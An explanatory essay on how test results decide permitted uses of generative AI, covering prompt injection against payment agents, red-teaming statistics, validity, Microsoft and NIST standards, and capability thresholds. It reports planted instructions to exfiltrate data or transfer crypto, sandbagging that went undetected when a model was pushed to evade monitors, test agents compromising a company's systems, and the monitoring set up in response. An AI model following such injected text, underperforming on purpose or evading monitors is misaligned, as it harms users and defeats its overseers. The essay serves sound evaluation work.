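# Using test results to decide what a generative AI system should and should not be used for

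## The uses, the tests and the people who decide

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or actions in response to requests, and the companies that build and buy them run tests to decide which uses to allow. Take an assistant that runs on a large language model and can read its owner's email. If it only drafts replies, and the owner reads each draft before sending it, a bad draft takes a minute to fix. Giving the same model access to a payment account is riskier, because strangers write some of the emails it reads and can hide instructions in them (this is prompt injection), which the model may follow. Testers can measure how often it does. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reproduces a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, whose text told the assistant to extract a name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing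 when the user had asked for research on the day's emails. *LivePI* (2026), a set of test attacks on AI agents, includes a note marked urgent that tells the model to transfer a small amount of cryptocurrency without the usual confirmation. If the model follows such a note, an assistant that only drafts replies produces an odd draft that its owner deletes, but an assistant that can make payments loses the money.

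An end-use is the task a system is actually used for, together with the setting and the kind of user. One model can have several end-uses, such as drafting replies and making payments. An end-use is narrower than a topic. In medicine, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires no expert review when a model explains in general how a treatment works, but if it recommends a dose for a particular patient, a qualified person has to review the recommendation before the patient gets it.

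An intended use is one that the developer, the company that makes the model, offers and says it supports. An unsupported use is one for which nobody has adequate evidence that the system works safely. A prohibited use is one that the developer's policy, a contract or the law forbids. A use can be prohibited for reasons other than missing evidence. A language model can write a decent student essay, for example, but OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid academic dishonesty. A museum that has a model translate its wall texts into a language in which nobody has tested it has no evidence that this works safely, but it probably breaks no rule. A developer can also advertise a use before testing it properly, which makes that use both intended and unsupported.

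In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, borrows terms from medicine, calling intended uses on-label and unintended but predictable uses off-label. The comparison fits a general-purpose model poorly. A drug comes with a list of conditions it treats, but when OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside programmers in 2020, it invited them to try virtually any English-language task and conceded that it could not anticipate all the consequences.

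A developer can only test the uses it thinks of, and OpenAI guessed wrong about some of the ways people would misuse GPT-3. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company first aimed its rules and detection at dangers such as political disinformation and malware. It then caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of outputs because it expected propagandists to generate long texts, but a pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations.

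An answer about the model also does not carry over to every product that contains it. The deployer, who puts the model to use in a product or organisation, adds instructions, tools, filters and a particular group of users, and any of these can change the risk. In its guidance for programmers who use its Gemini models, Google compares a haiku generator with a tool that helps law firms summarise documents and draft contracts. Errors in the legal tool are likely to do more damage, but the haiku generator may attract a wider range of users and so more attempts to break it. Google adds that an application may be less likely to cause harm than an otherwise identical one if experts review its outputs before anyone acts on them. Developers can measure such differences. In 2026 Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.1 on the claude.ai website and found that the site's standing safety instructions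 improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

### What the tests measure

Tests of dangerous ability measure how much a model could help someone do serious harm. Testers give the model tasks such as breaking into a computer network or planning work with a pathogen. They sometimes also compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet and textbooks. The difference between what the two groups can do is called the uplift. Developers may also set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards or tighter limits on use.

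A safeguard is any measure that makes a harmful use harder. Examples include refusal training, account checks, monitoring and classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that judge whether to allow a request or an answer. Developers test safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. They look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get a model to do what its safeguards should block, and especially for universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of requests. Testers also count the harmless requests that a system refuses, since a model that refused everything would pass every other safeguard test. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models.

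Agents, meaning systems that act through tools such as a browser or an email account, need their own tests for hijacking by outsiders and for overreach, where the agent does more than its user authorised. The usual measure for hijacking is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their aim. A good result in conversation is weak evidence about an agent. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), prompt injections seldom succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 when they came directly through chat, but succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. Securing the payment itself may not help much either. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes a red-teaming of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the agent draws up a cryptographically signed payment mandate. Instructions planted in product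 descriptions swayed the agent's choice before the signing, so the mandate had a valid signature but was for a purchase the user did not want.

The simplest tests measure accuracy, or how often the system gets the task right. The deployer is often better placed than the developer to run them, because it has the real documents and knows how serious an error would be. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that Algolia, a search company, ran GPT-3 on 2.1 million news articles and saw a precision of 91% or better, meaning that at least 91% of the answers returned were correct. That may be good enough for searching a news archive, but it would be alarming for drug doses. Google therefore advises deployers to think about the minimum acceptable score before they test, and to consider looking at the worst cases more than at the average.

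A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. This problem affects all of these tests to some degree.

Test results can count against a use because the model is too weak for it or because the model is too strong to offer openly. In its card for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, which Hugging Face quotes on its page for the model, OpenAI declines to support uses that "require the generated text to be true", because the model does not distinguish fact from fiction. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for work such as reproducing software vulnerabilities and testing whether attacks on them succeed. Customers need separate approval to get it. A high score for exploiting flaws can qualify a model for use by a security team and also be the reason to keep it from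 everyone else. As models improve, excessive strength tends to replace weakness as the objection to a use.

### From a result to a decision

The possible decisions run, roughly, from mild to strict:

- Document a limit. The developer or deployer writes down what the system does badly and relies on users to take notice. Developers often do this in a system card, their published report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards.
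- Require human review. The system may prepare a loan decision or a diagnosis, but a person has to check it before it takes effect.
- Remove a tool or permission. The email assistant keeps the inbox and loses the payment account. Google suggests a similar retreat for text: an application could expand on an outline or offer alternative phrasings, and leave the writing of whole replies alone.
- Block a class of requests. OpenAI (2021) barred adult content from GPT-3 because its system could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable use. The price is that acceptable uses go too.
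- Restrict an ability to vetted users. Programmes of this kind go by the name of trusted access. Anthropic runs one for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, and applicants who qualify get adjusted safeguards.
- Withhold the model. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* recommends that developers define the circumstances in which they should not release a model at all.

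One product can combine several of these. OpenAI required users of its browsing agent, o3 Operator, to watch the agent at work on email sites. It also had the agent ask for confirmation before completing a transaction and refuse the riskiest tasks.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The version in force since November 20, 2026 refers to high-stakes "actions", including transactions and submissions, so the rule can now cover an agent that makes consequential payments on its own. OpenAI describes the change as a clarification and cites no test result for it. Usage policies commonly cite none, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which limits rest on evidence and which on general caution.

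A developer that runs the model on its own computers can take and reverse every step on the list. It gives up most of that power if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because others can then run the model themselves. Partnership on AI points out that the original developer cannot shut down what others build. In 2020, OpenAI gave this as one reason for offering GPT-3 only through its own servers.

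Deployers can take the first five steps within their own products, and they can decline to use the model instead of withholding it. They can set stricter limits than the developer does, but they need its agreement to set looser ones. Companies between the developer and the deployer also set conditions. Databricks, a cloud data company, tells customers who generate code with OpenAI's models to have a person review it before it goes into production.

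Governments can forbid a use by law, or require human review or documentation. NTIA notes, for example, that the EU's AI Act requires those responsible for high-risk systems, mainly developers, to disclose information about them. Governments also bargain as large customers. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions by contract for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Whoever allows a use also accepts the residual risk, which is what remains once safeguards and limits are in place, often on behalf of people who had no part in the decision.

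### Model cards and the review of GPT-3 applications

Written limits on a model's use usually follow the form set out in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Faults in commercial systems, such as face recognition that did worst on darker-skinned women, had come to light only after the systems were in use. The card has fields for intended uses, intended users and "out-of-scope uses", the last modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. Its examples of out-of-scope uses were modest, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). The two sample cards covered a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, each with a single job, and the out-of-scope field has since had to cover more. *Documenting Ethical Considerations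 in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found developers using it both for tasks their model was not designed for and for tasks where the stakes seemed too high. The card of Falcon-180B, a large open model, lists production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope, which leaves the decision about production use entirely to the deployer. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) adds potential misuse to the field, which therefore now covers both unsupported and prohibited uses.

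OpenAI was much stricter with GPT-3. From 2020 it reviewed each application before it went live, asking how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it, and how the applicant planned to deal with misuse. For a time, the request form called for a video of the application handling at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, and OpenAI promised an answer typically within two business days. More than 300 applications were running by March 2021. In the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that the rules had changed midway through development and shut the product out. OpenAI stopped requiring developers to wait for approval in October 2022 and dropped registration in November. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, from March 2023, credits better automated monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into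 their apps* adds that OpenAI had been approving the overwhelming majority of applications. That approval rate is weaker evidence against review than it looks, since the prospect of a review may have kept the worst proposals away. Monitoring also mostly catches a bad use after it has begun. OpenAI still requires advance approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that give others direct access to its models.

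## How a test result can settle whether a use is acceptable

OpenAI's reviewers judged GPT-3 applications mostly from descriptions. Tests give reviewers firmer evidence, but a result such as "no failures in 300 attacks" settles nothing until someone ties it to a particular use and decides how much harm from that use would be too much. Take an assistant that reads a company's incoming invoices and pays them. A sound decision about it takes seven steps:

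1. Name the use. "Office assistance" is too wide to test. "Paying invoices of up to $20,000 without a person checking each one" is narrow enough.
2. Name the harm. Here it is a payment to a fraudster who has hidden instructions in an invoice. The agent may also misread an honest invoice, but that harm needs a test of its own.
3. Choose a measure and a pass mark before testing. The measure could be the attack success rate, and the pass mark is then the highest rate the company will accept. People who have already seen the result can easily talk themselves into a mark that the system just clears. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which pulls together recommendations on AI evaluation, includes registering the test protocol in advance.
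4. Test the system as it will run, with the same model version, instructions, tools, filters and payment limits.
5. Estimate the residual risk from the failure rate, the number of attacks to expect and the damage each success would do.
6. Decide. The company can allow the use, refuse it, or change it (by lowering the payment limit, say) and estimate again.
7. Name what would reopen the decision, such as a new model version, a new tool or a successful attack on another customer.

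Guidance on testing often stops before the fifth step. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, does not cover interpreting results or red-teaming. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, says evaluators should state which decision a score is meant for before they interpret a difference between scores.

### From 300 clean tests to a yearly loss

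The fifth step rests on a short formula:

*expected harm = number of exposures × chance of failure per exposure × cost of a failure that is not caught*

An exposure is an occasion on which the system could fail in the specified way. For the invoice agent, it is an invoice containing an attack. If a filter or an employee stops some of the bad payments, the chance of failure should count only those that get through. The formula is a version of a common definition of risk. The generative AI profile (AI 600-1) of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the seriousness of its consequences.

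Suppose the agent is given 300 attack tests and passes them all. Its measured failure rate is zero, so the formula gives an expected harm of zero for payments of any size. That estimate is far too optimistic, because an agent that fails once in a thousand attacks would also pass all 300 tests about three times in four.

A safer figure to put into the formula is the highest failure rate that still fits the result reasonably well. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1% and 300 tests, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An agent with a rate above 1% would pass all 300 tests less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. For other numbers of tests, the bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is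 about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This shortcut, called the "rule of three", applies only when the agent passes every test. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Now suppose that attackers send the company 10 poisoned invoices a day, or 3,650 a year. At a rate of 1%, about 36 of them succeed. The damage depends on what the agent is able to do:

| Use | Cost of an uncaught failure | Upper bound on yearly harm |
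|---|---|---|
| Summarises invoices and cannot act on them | $10 of wasted time | about $365 |
| Pays invoices of up to $20,000 | $20,000 | about $730,000 |
| Pays invoices of up to $200 | $200 | about $7,300 |

These are upper limits, and the real losses could be much smaller. Even so, 300 tests are plenty for the summariser, whose worst failure is a nuisance, but far too few for the agent that can pay out $20,000. To bring that agent's limit down to $7,300 by testing alone, the company would need 30,000 tests without a failure. Capping each payment at $200 would bring it down to the same figure without any more tests, provided that an attacker cannot get round the cap by making many small payments. This is a good reason to remove permissions before paying for more tests.

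The yearly average also does not show how soon the first loss is likely to come. At 10 attacks a day, the company receives 100 attempts in ten days. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds in that time is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Even this assumes that attackers keep drawing at random from the same pool of attacks as the testers. Real attackers look at what failed and change it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* expects people who misuse AI to persist and keep trying new techniques against the company's guardrails. The 1% was a bound on the average success rate over attacks like the 300 that the testers chose. An attacker needs only one attack that works and can then reuse it, perhaps against every other customer of the same product. The bound therefore does not hold against people who adapt, and testing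 more attacks of the same kind does not fix this. Testers can let skilled red-teamers adapt too and record how long they tried, but the result then depends on how good those red-teamers were. Measured attack success rates vary widely with the method of attack and should be read with these limits in mind.

The tests may also be less independent than they look. If the 300 attacks are 10 attacks in 30 wordings each, and all wordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the company has run closer to 10 tests. The bound is then about 26%.

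The rule of three is more reliable for ordinary errors, such as misreading the total on an honest invoice, because nobody is searching for invoices that the agent will misread. A random sample of last year's invoices gives a reasonable bound on this year's error rate, as long as the invoices have not changed much.

### Whether the test resembles the use

The bound carries over only if the test measures what the decision is about. Researchers call this validity, a term from psychology and educational testing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on the evaluation of AI agents, sets out three kinds of evidence for it. One is content validity, which is whether the test covers the full range of what it claims to measure. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that claims to measure how well agents use tools may cover only the part that is easy to score automatically, such as whether calls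 to other programs succeed. A test of the invoice agent that used only typed PDFs would lack content validity if a third of the suppliers sent scans.

A test has criterion validity if its score correlates with some outcome outside the test. The deployer mostly cares about predictive validity, where a better score predicts fewer bad payments later. The remaining evidence comes from comparing tests with each other. A score for resisting attacks should correlate with other scores for resisting attacks (convergent evidence) and should not simply track something unrelated, such as a general reluctance to pay anybody (discriminant evidence).

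Evidence of this sort is scarce. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most lacked even a calculation as simple as the rule of three. About two thirds gave no human baseline, which a deployer needs if an employee would otherwise do the work. *EvalSafetyGap* correctly points out that a difference reported without these statistics is not necessarily noise, but a buyer cannot tell which differences are noise.

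*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied convergent and discriminant comparisons to 56 benchmarks and found the method circular, because few benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated, and a new one can only be compared with others that may be invalid themselves. The paper also notes that accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. An employer who wants to screen job applications with such a model may therefore have only one bias score to go on, from a task that does not resemble reading a CV.

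A score can be a valid measure of ability and still not support a decision about use. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues this using a method from the educational testing theorist Michael Kane, who treats the use of a score as a chain of inferences that each need support. For the invoice agent, the chain might be that it resisted these 300 attacks, so it resists attacks of this kind, so it will resist them inside this company's software, so losses will stay under the limit. A developer can supply good evidence for the early inferences but knows little about the company's suppliers, software and staff, on which the later ones depend.

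Deployers could check more of the chain if they could see each test question and the model's answer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that without such data, any later claim in the chain lacks justification. But if the questions are published, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which would make later scores less meaningful. A new NIST programme instead tests models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Releasing old questions and keeping new ones private would let deployers check some results while keeping new tests unseen.

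Scoring also introduces errors. Microsoft's research group on measurement found significant validity gaps in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of one AI system to grade another, and concluded that both can make judgments about safety unreliable. In the invoice example, if the grader misses half of the successful attacks, 300 apparent passes support a bound of about 2%, and the possible yearly loss doubles to nearly $1.5 million. Evaluation awareness could raise both figures further, by an unknown amount.

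If a company cannot make its test match the intended use, it can sometimes limit the use to what it tested. Microsoft did something like this with Copilot Health, which answers health questions from a person's own records and data from wearable devices. More than 250 licensed clinicians and members of the public evaluated it, and the company did separate research with users. In May 2026 Microsoft opened the product to selected US adults whose demographics matched those of the people in the user research. It had less evidence that the product would be safe for teenagers and people in other countries, though it may well be just as safe for them.

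### Microsoft's rule on fitness for purpose

Microsoft has made much of this reasoning company procedure. Version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022), written for its product teams, includes a goal called "fit for purpose" (A3). The goal applies to every AI system the company makes, one intended use at a time.

The team first documents how the system will solve the problem behind each intended use. For each model in the system, it then records how well the inputs and outputs represent the concepts they stand for, and how far the results are likely to generalise beyond the training and test data. The team has to answer these questions of validity before it has any results.

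The team then sets "Responsible Release Criteria", Microsoft's term for pass marks. These consist of a concise definition of the problem and a criterion for each performance metric and each type of error. Separate criteria for types of error matter for something like the invoice agent, which could be 99% accurate overall and still pay a fraudster every time it made a mistake. The team writes an evaluation plan, carries it out, documents the results before release and decides how often to repeat the tests. Customers then receive a list of the intended uses and the evidence that the system is fit for each one.

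Microsoft's Rule A3.7 applies when an intended use "is not supported by evidence", or when later evidence shows that the system is unfit for it. Microsoft must then either remove the use from its customer materials and tell current customers about the problem, act to close the gap, or discontinue the system. In each case it must also revise and publish the documentation. Few companies have put in writing that missing evidence alone is grounds for withdrawing a use.

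The rule has three weaknesses. Taking a use out of the customer materials makes it unsupported but does not block it, so customers can ignore the notice and carry on. The Standard also sets no numerical thresholds, so each team picks its own criteria, and nothing in A3 prevents a team from picking easy ones. Finally, under a neighbouring goal on human oversight, a system that misses its criteria is not automatically withheld from release. The team consults its reviewers and plans how to manage the gap "until it can be closed".

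Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs an additional check on riskier systems, called the Sensitive Uses review. A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The company's examples are a system that prioritises access to healthcare, a safety alarm in a factory, and cameras in public spaces that could discourage people from assembling. The office received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. These figures count submissions, not how many uses the office refused or changed.

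One of those cases was Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars in a company's Microsoft 365 account. The reviewers identified jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy as the main risks, and the product team tested for them. Microsoft reports that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no figure, pass mark or baseline, so an outsider cannot check the decision. The limits on use are much clearer, and they cover all three terms of the harm formula. Cowork needs the user's explicit approval before it sends or modifies content, which lets the user catch failures. It has no permissions beyond the user's own, which limits the damage from failures the user misses. Microsoft offered it through an early-access programme in March 2026, three months before general release, which kept the number of exposures down at first. The approval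 rule has an exception that could help an attacker, because Cowork does not ask if the user already gave permission in the initial instructions.

Microsoft has since replaced version 2. The new Standard, introduced in *Responsible AI in 2026*, distinguishes between models, platform services and applications, and between the company's roles as developer and deployer. Core requirements always apply, and others apply only in particular scenarios, such as agents or systems with strong hacking abilities. This fixes a weakness of version 2, which predated ChatGPT and assumed that a team could list its system's uses. The announcement doesn't mention A3.7 or a successor, so it is unclear whether the new Standard keeps the rule.

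### NIST's profile for generative AI

NIST's profile, published in July 2024, covers much of the same material for organisations of every kind. It is voluntary and consists mainly of suggested actions, and each organisation picks the ones that fit. One suggested action is to set minimum thresholds for performance and review them as part of a "go/no-go" decision on deployment. Another is to prepare a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk.

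The profile is also blunter than Microsoft's Standard about weak evidence. It tells organisations not to extrapolate from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments", such as testing models on video games or on professional exams written for people. A bar exam is a reasonable test for human candidates because people who can pass it usually have other skills that a lawyer needs, but nobody has shown that the same holds for language models. The profile warns that jailbreak tests, too, may fail to assess validity or reliability systematically. It suggests that organisations model the measurement error in each metric they use before deployment, which would deal with problems like the careless grader.

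Microsoft's A3 starts from a list of intended uses, while NIST pays more attention to unlisted uses. NIST advises organisations to reassess the risks when they move a model into a new domain and to set up warning systems that detect when users have done so on their own. It also suggests setting criteria in advance for deactivating a system, either altogether or for one "context of use". This amounts to the seventh step and is more demanding than A3.7, which applies once contrary evidence has come to light but does not require anyone to decide beforehand what evidence would count. However, Microsoft's rule binds its own teams, while NIST does not penalise organisations that ignore its profile.

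NIST has not replaced AI 600-1. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still lists the document, although the agency is revising the general framework it belongs to. Newer documents cover narrower topics. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft on how to run benchmark tests of language models from CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards and testing. AI 800-3, written for buyers as well as developers, offers statistical models for the uncertainty in test scores and applies them to 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. It estimates how a model would do on the wider set of questions a benchmark is supposed to represent, which is closer to what a buyer needs than the score on the test questions alone. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and defences against them,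 open for comment until December 18.

A technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, which reports on NIST's plans for handling failures after release. For example, an invoice agent that no attacker can fool may still pay the same bill twice.

### Who decides how much harm is too much

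The arithmetic does not show that a possible loss of $7,300 a year is acceptable and one of $730,000 is not. Critics of numerical thresholds object that somebody chose the limit and that the decimal places make the choice look like a finding. The objection also applies to the confidence level, since the 95% in the rule of three is a convention. A company that wanted 99% confidence would get a bound of about 1.5% from the same 300 passes, and a possible loss of about $1.1 million. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, and that is a moral or practical matter.

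Value judgments begin before the first test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which examines power and injustice in AI evaluation, distinguishes a broad background concept, the more precise version that testers settle on, the measuring instrument, and the measurements themselves. "Harm" is a broad concept. For the invoice agent, the company narrowed it to stolen money, which left out, for instance, the small supplier who goes unpaid for a month because the agent mistook an honest invoice for an attack. Adding up expected harm involves another choice, because the formula treats 73,000 people losing $10 each the same as one person losing $730,000.

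The companies and agencies concede much of this. In its 2022 Standard, Microsoft asks teams to reduce differences in performance between demographic groups, but recognises that "it is seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs" and refers them to a lawyer. NIST observes that when the possible harm is a disparity between groups, people can disagree about the right baseline and so about whether there is any harm. Testers of Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-1 noticed that it could put children into pictures when the request only implied them, as in a request for people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filter more sensitive, knowing that it would also block some harmless pictures, and judged this appropriate for the sake of child safety. Most people would probably agree. But the test could only show how many pictures each setting would block, so the team had to decide how many harmless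 ones it was willing to lose.

The critics are right that a test alone cannot settle whether a use is acceptable, but it can settle whether the use meets a stated limit, whatever the values of the person reading the result. Even if a company is relaxed about fraud, 300 tests without a failure are too few to support a claimed failure rate of 0.01%. Writing the limit down beforehand also lets other people dispute it. A reviewer who simply "feels comfortable" with a system is making the same value judgement, but it is much harder to dispute because no limit is stated.

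Who sets the limit on risk matters more when other people bear the harm. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, though it suggests asking affected communities which uses are unacceptable. This is mostly fair for a company that uses an AI agent to handle invoices, since the company loses its own money if it sets the limit badly. But an organisation that uses AI to decide who gets a hospital appointment is setting a limit on the risk to patients, and it saves money if that limit is loose.

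## Tests of dangerous ability and the restricted release of strong models

Releasing a model that can break into well-protected computers puts people at risk, including those who have never used it. The largest developers therefore test new models for a short list of dangerous abilities, mainly in hacking and biology. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decided to offer access to some hacking abilities only to vetted security teams.

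### How the tests work

Hacking is easier to test than biology because success is easy to check. Testers can give a model a known software flaw, ask for an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a program do something it should not, and then run the exploit to see whether it works. A harder test asks the model to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Attack exercises are harder still, because the model gets only a goal and has to find its own way into a practice network.

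OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of increasing difficulty on GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks for exploits of known flaws, but the flaws may have been in its training data, and a perfect score cannot show how much harder a task it could have done. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got its own code to run much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and wrote far less text in doing so. It also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers.

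Twenty flaws in one piece of software are a narrow sample, so OpenAI also had experts lead assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra chained exploits to escape the browser's sandbox, the isolated space where web pages run, and execute commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control. These demonstrations show that the model can carry out such attacks, but not how often it succeeds, and OpenAI does not say how much the experts steered it.

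Testers of biological ability test parts of the task, because they cannot let a model help someone make a pathogen and then see whether it works. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers questions about bioweapons, long tasks in virology, a test of evading the checks on DNA orders, and red-teaming by experts. A model could do well on all of these and still be of little use to a person who has to put the parts together.

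An uplift trial comes closer to answering that question because it tests people along with the model. Anthropic ran a trial comparing comprehensive plans for acquiring a bioweapon that participants drafted with and without the model's help. The trial helped Anthropic rule out a dangerous level of uplift for Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker of two models it released together. Anthropic could not rule this out for the stronger model, Opus 4, based on its biology tests as a whole. It released Opus 4 to the public under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a stricter set of safeguards.

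The trial may overstate the danger because a written plan leaves out the laboratory work, where many attempts would presumably fail. It may also understate the danger if the participants had too little practice with the model to get the most out of it. Anthropic published few details that would help an outsider assess either possibility or understand why it set the uplift threshold where it did.

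Trials with few participants also give imprecise estimates of how much a model helps. Suppose ten people with only the internet score 30 points out of 100 on average, ten people with the model score 45, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the 15-point difference is √(20²/10 + 20²/10), or about 9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 34. The model may have been no help, or it may have more than doubled the average score. With 100 people in each group and the same averages and standard deviations, the interval would shrink to about 9 to 21. If the developer's threshold is a doubling of the score, which would take a 30-point gain, only the larger trial rules out an effect that large.

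Any of these tests can miss an ability the model has. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools and prompts may bring out more later. A model could also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected in tests where the company pushed it to evade its monitors. This makes low scores harder to trust, and developers rely on low scores when they declare a model safe to release openly. It does not cast doubt on Astra's high scores in hacking, since a model cannot fake a working exploit.

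### From a score to a capability threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then asks what minimum set of abilities a model would need for each.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, counts among severe harms any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It sets out three tiers of ability for hacking, three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and three for loss of control. In shortened form, the tiers for hacking and biology are:

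| Tier | Hacking | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with known methods of attack | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts |
| 2 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats |
| 3 | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without human help |

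Words such as "many" and "meaningful" are open to interpretation. To reduce this ambiguity, OpenAI runs tests that stand in for each threshold and sets the relevant levels of performance beforehand. It recognises that these tests can help show that a model is below a threshold but cannot establish that the model has reached it. For example, a model that fails to exploit known flaws is unlikely to break into hardened systems through unknown ones, but a model that succeeds may still fail against real-world defences that the test left out. After a high score, OpenAI therefore considers other evidence, such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations, and makes what it calls a holistic judgment. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule out that the model had reached it.

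For the second biology tier, OpenAI compares the model's help with an unusual baseline, the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. If it compared each model with the previous one, ten small improvements could add up to a large uplift without any of them crossing the tier's threshold.

Some dangers do not fit this scheme well. OpenAI has not yet defined tiers for large-scale manipulation, and it considers monitoring after release a better way to address that danger than testing beforehand. It also concedes that nobody can fully study a model's usefulness for nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

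### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to cyber defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Restricting access to a whole model is simple to administer because the developer does not have to sort harmful hacking requests from harmless ones in millions of public conversations. But people outside the programme also cannot use the model for ordinary work such as writing and analysis.

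OpenAI offered Astra to the public with some abilities held back. On August 7, 2026, while the model was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its older internal policy, a model is Critical if it meets either of the conditions for hacking in the third tier above. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had not gone above "High".

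OpenAI was already dealing with the consequences of a weaker model's hacking. During a test called ExploitGym, AI agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a model could do damage before any customer had used it. OpenAI therefore had to guard against the possibility that criminals would use Astra and the possibility that Astra would attack someone's computers without being told to.

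Vetting customers does not reduce the second danger, so OpenAI slowed development as well as release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns by trial and reward. The company used the pause to better isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

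The new monitoring covers all of Astra's tool use, both inside and outside the company. Within OpenAI's research systems, detectors first read the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. Staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

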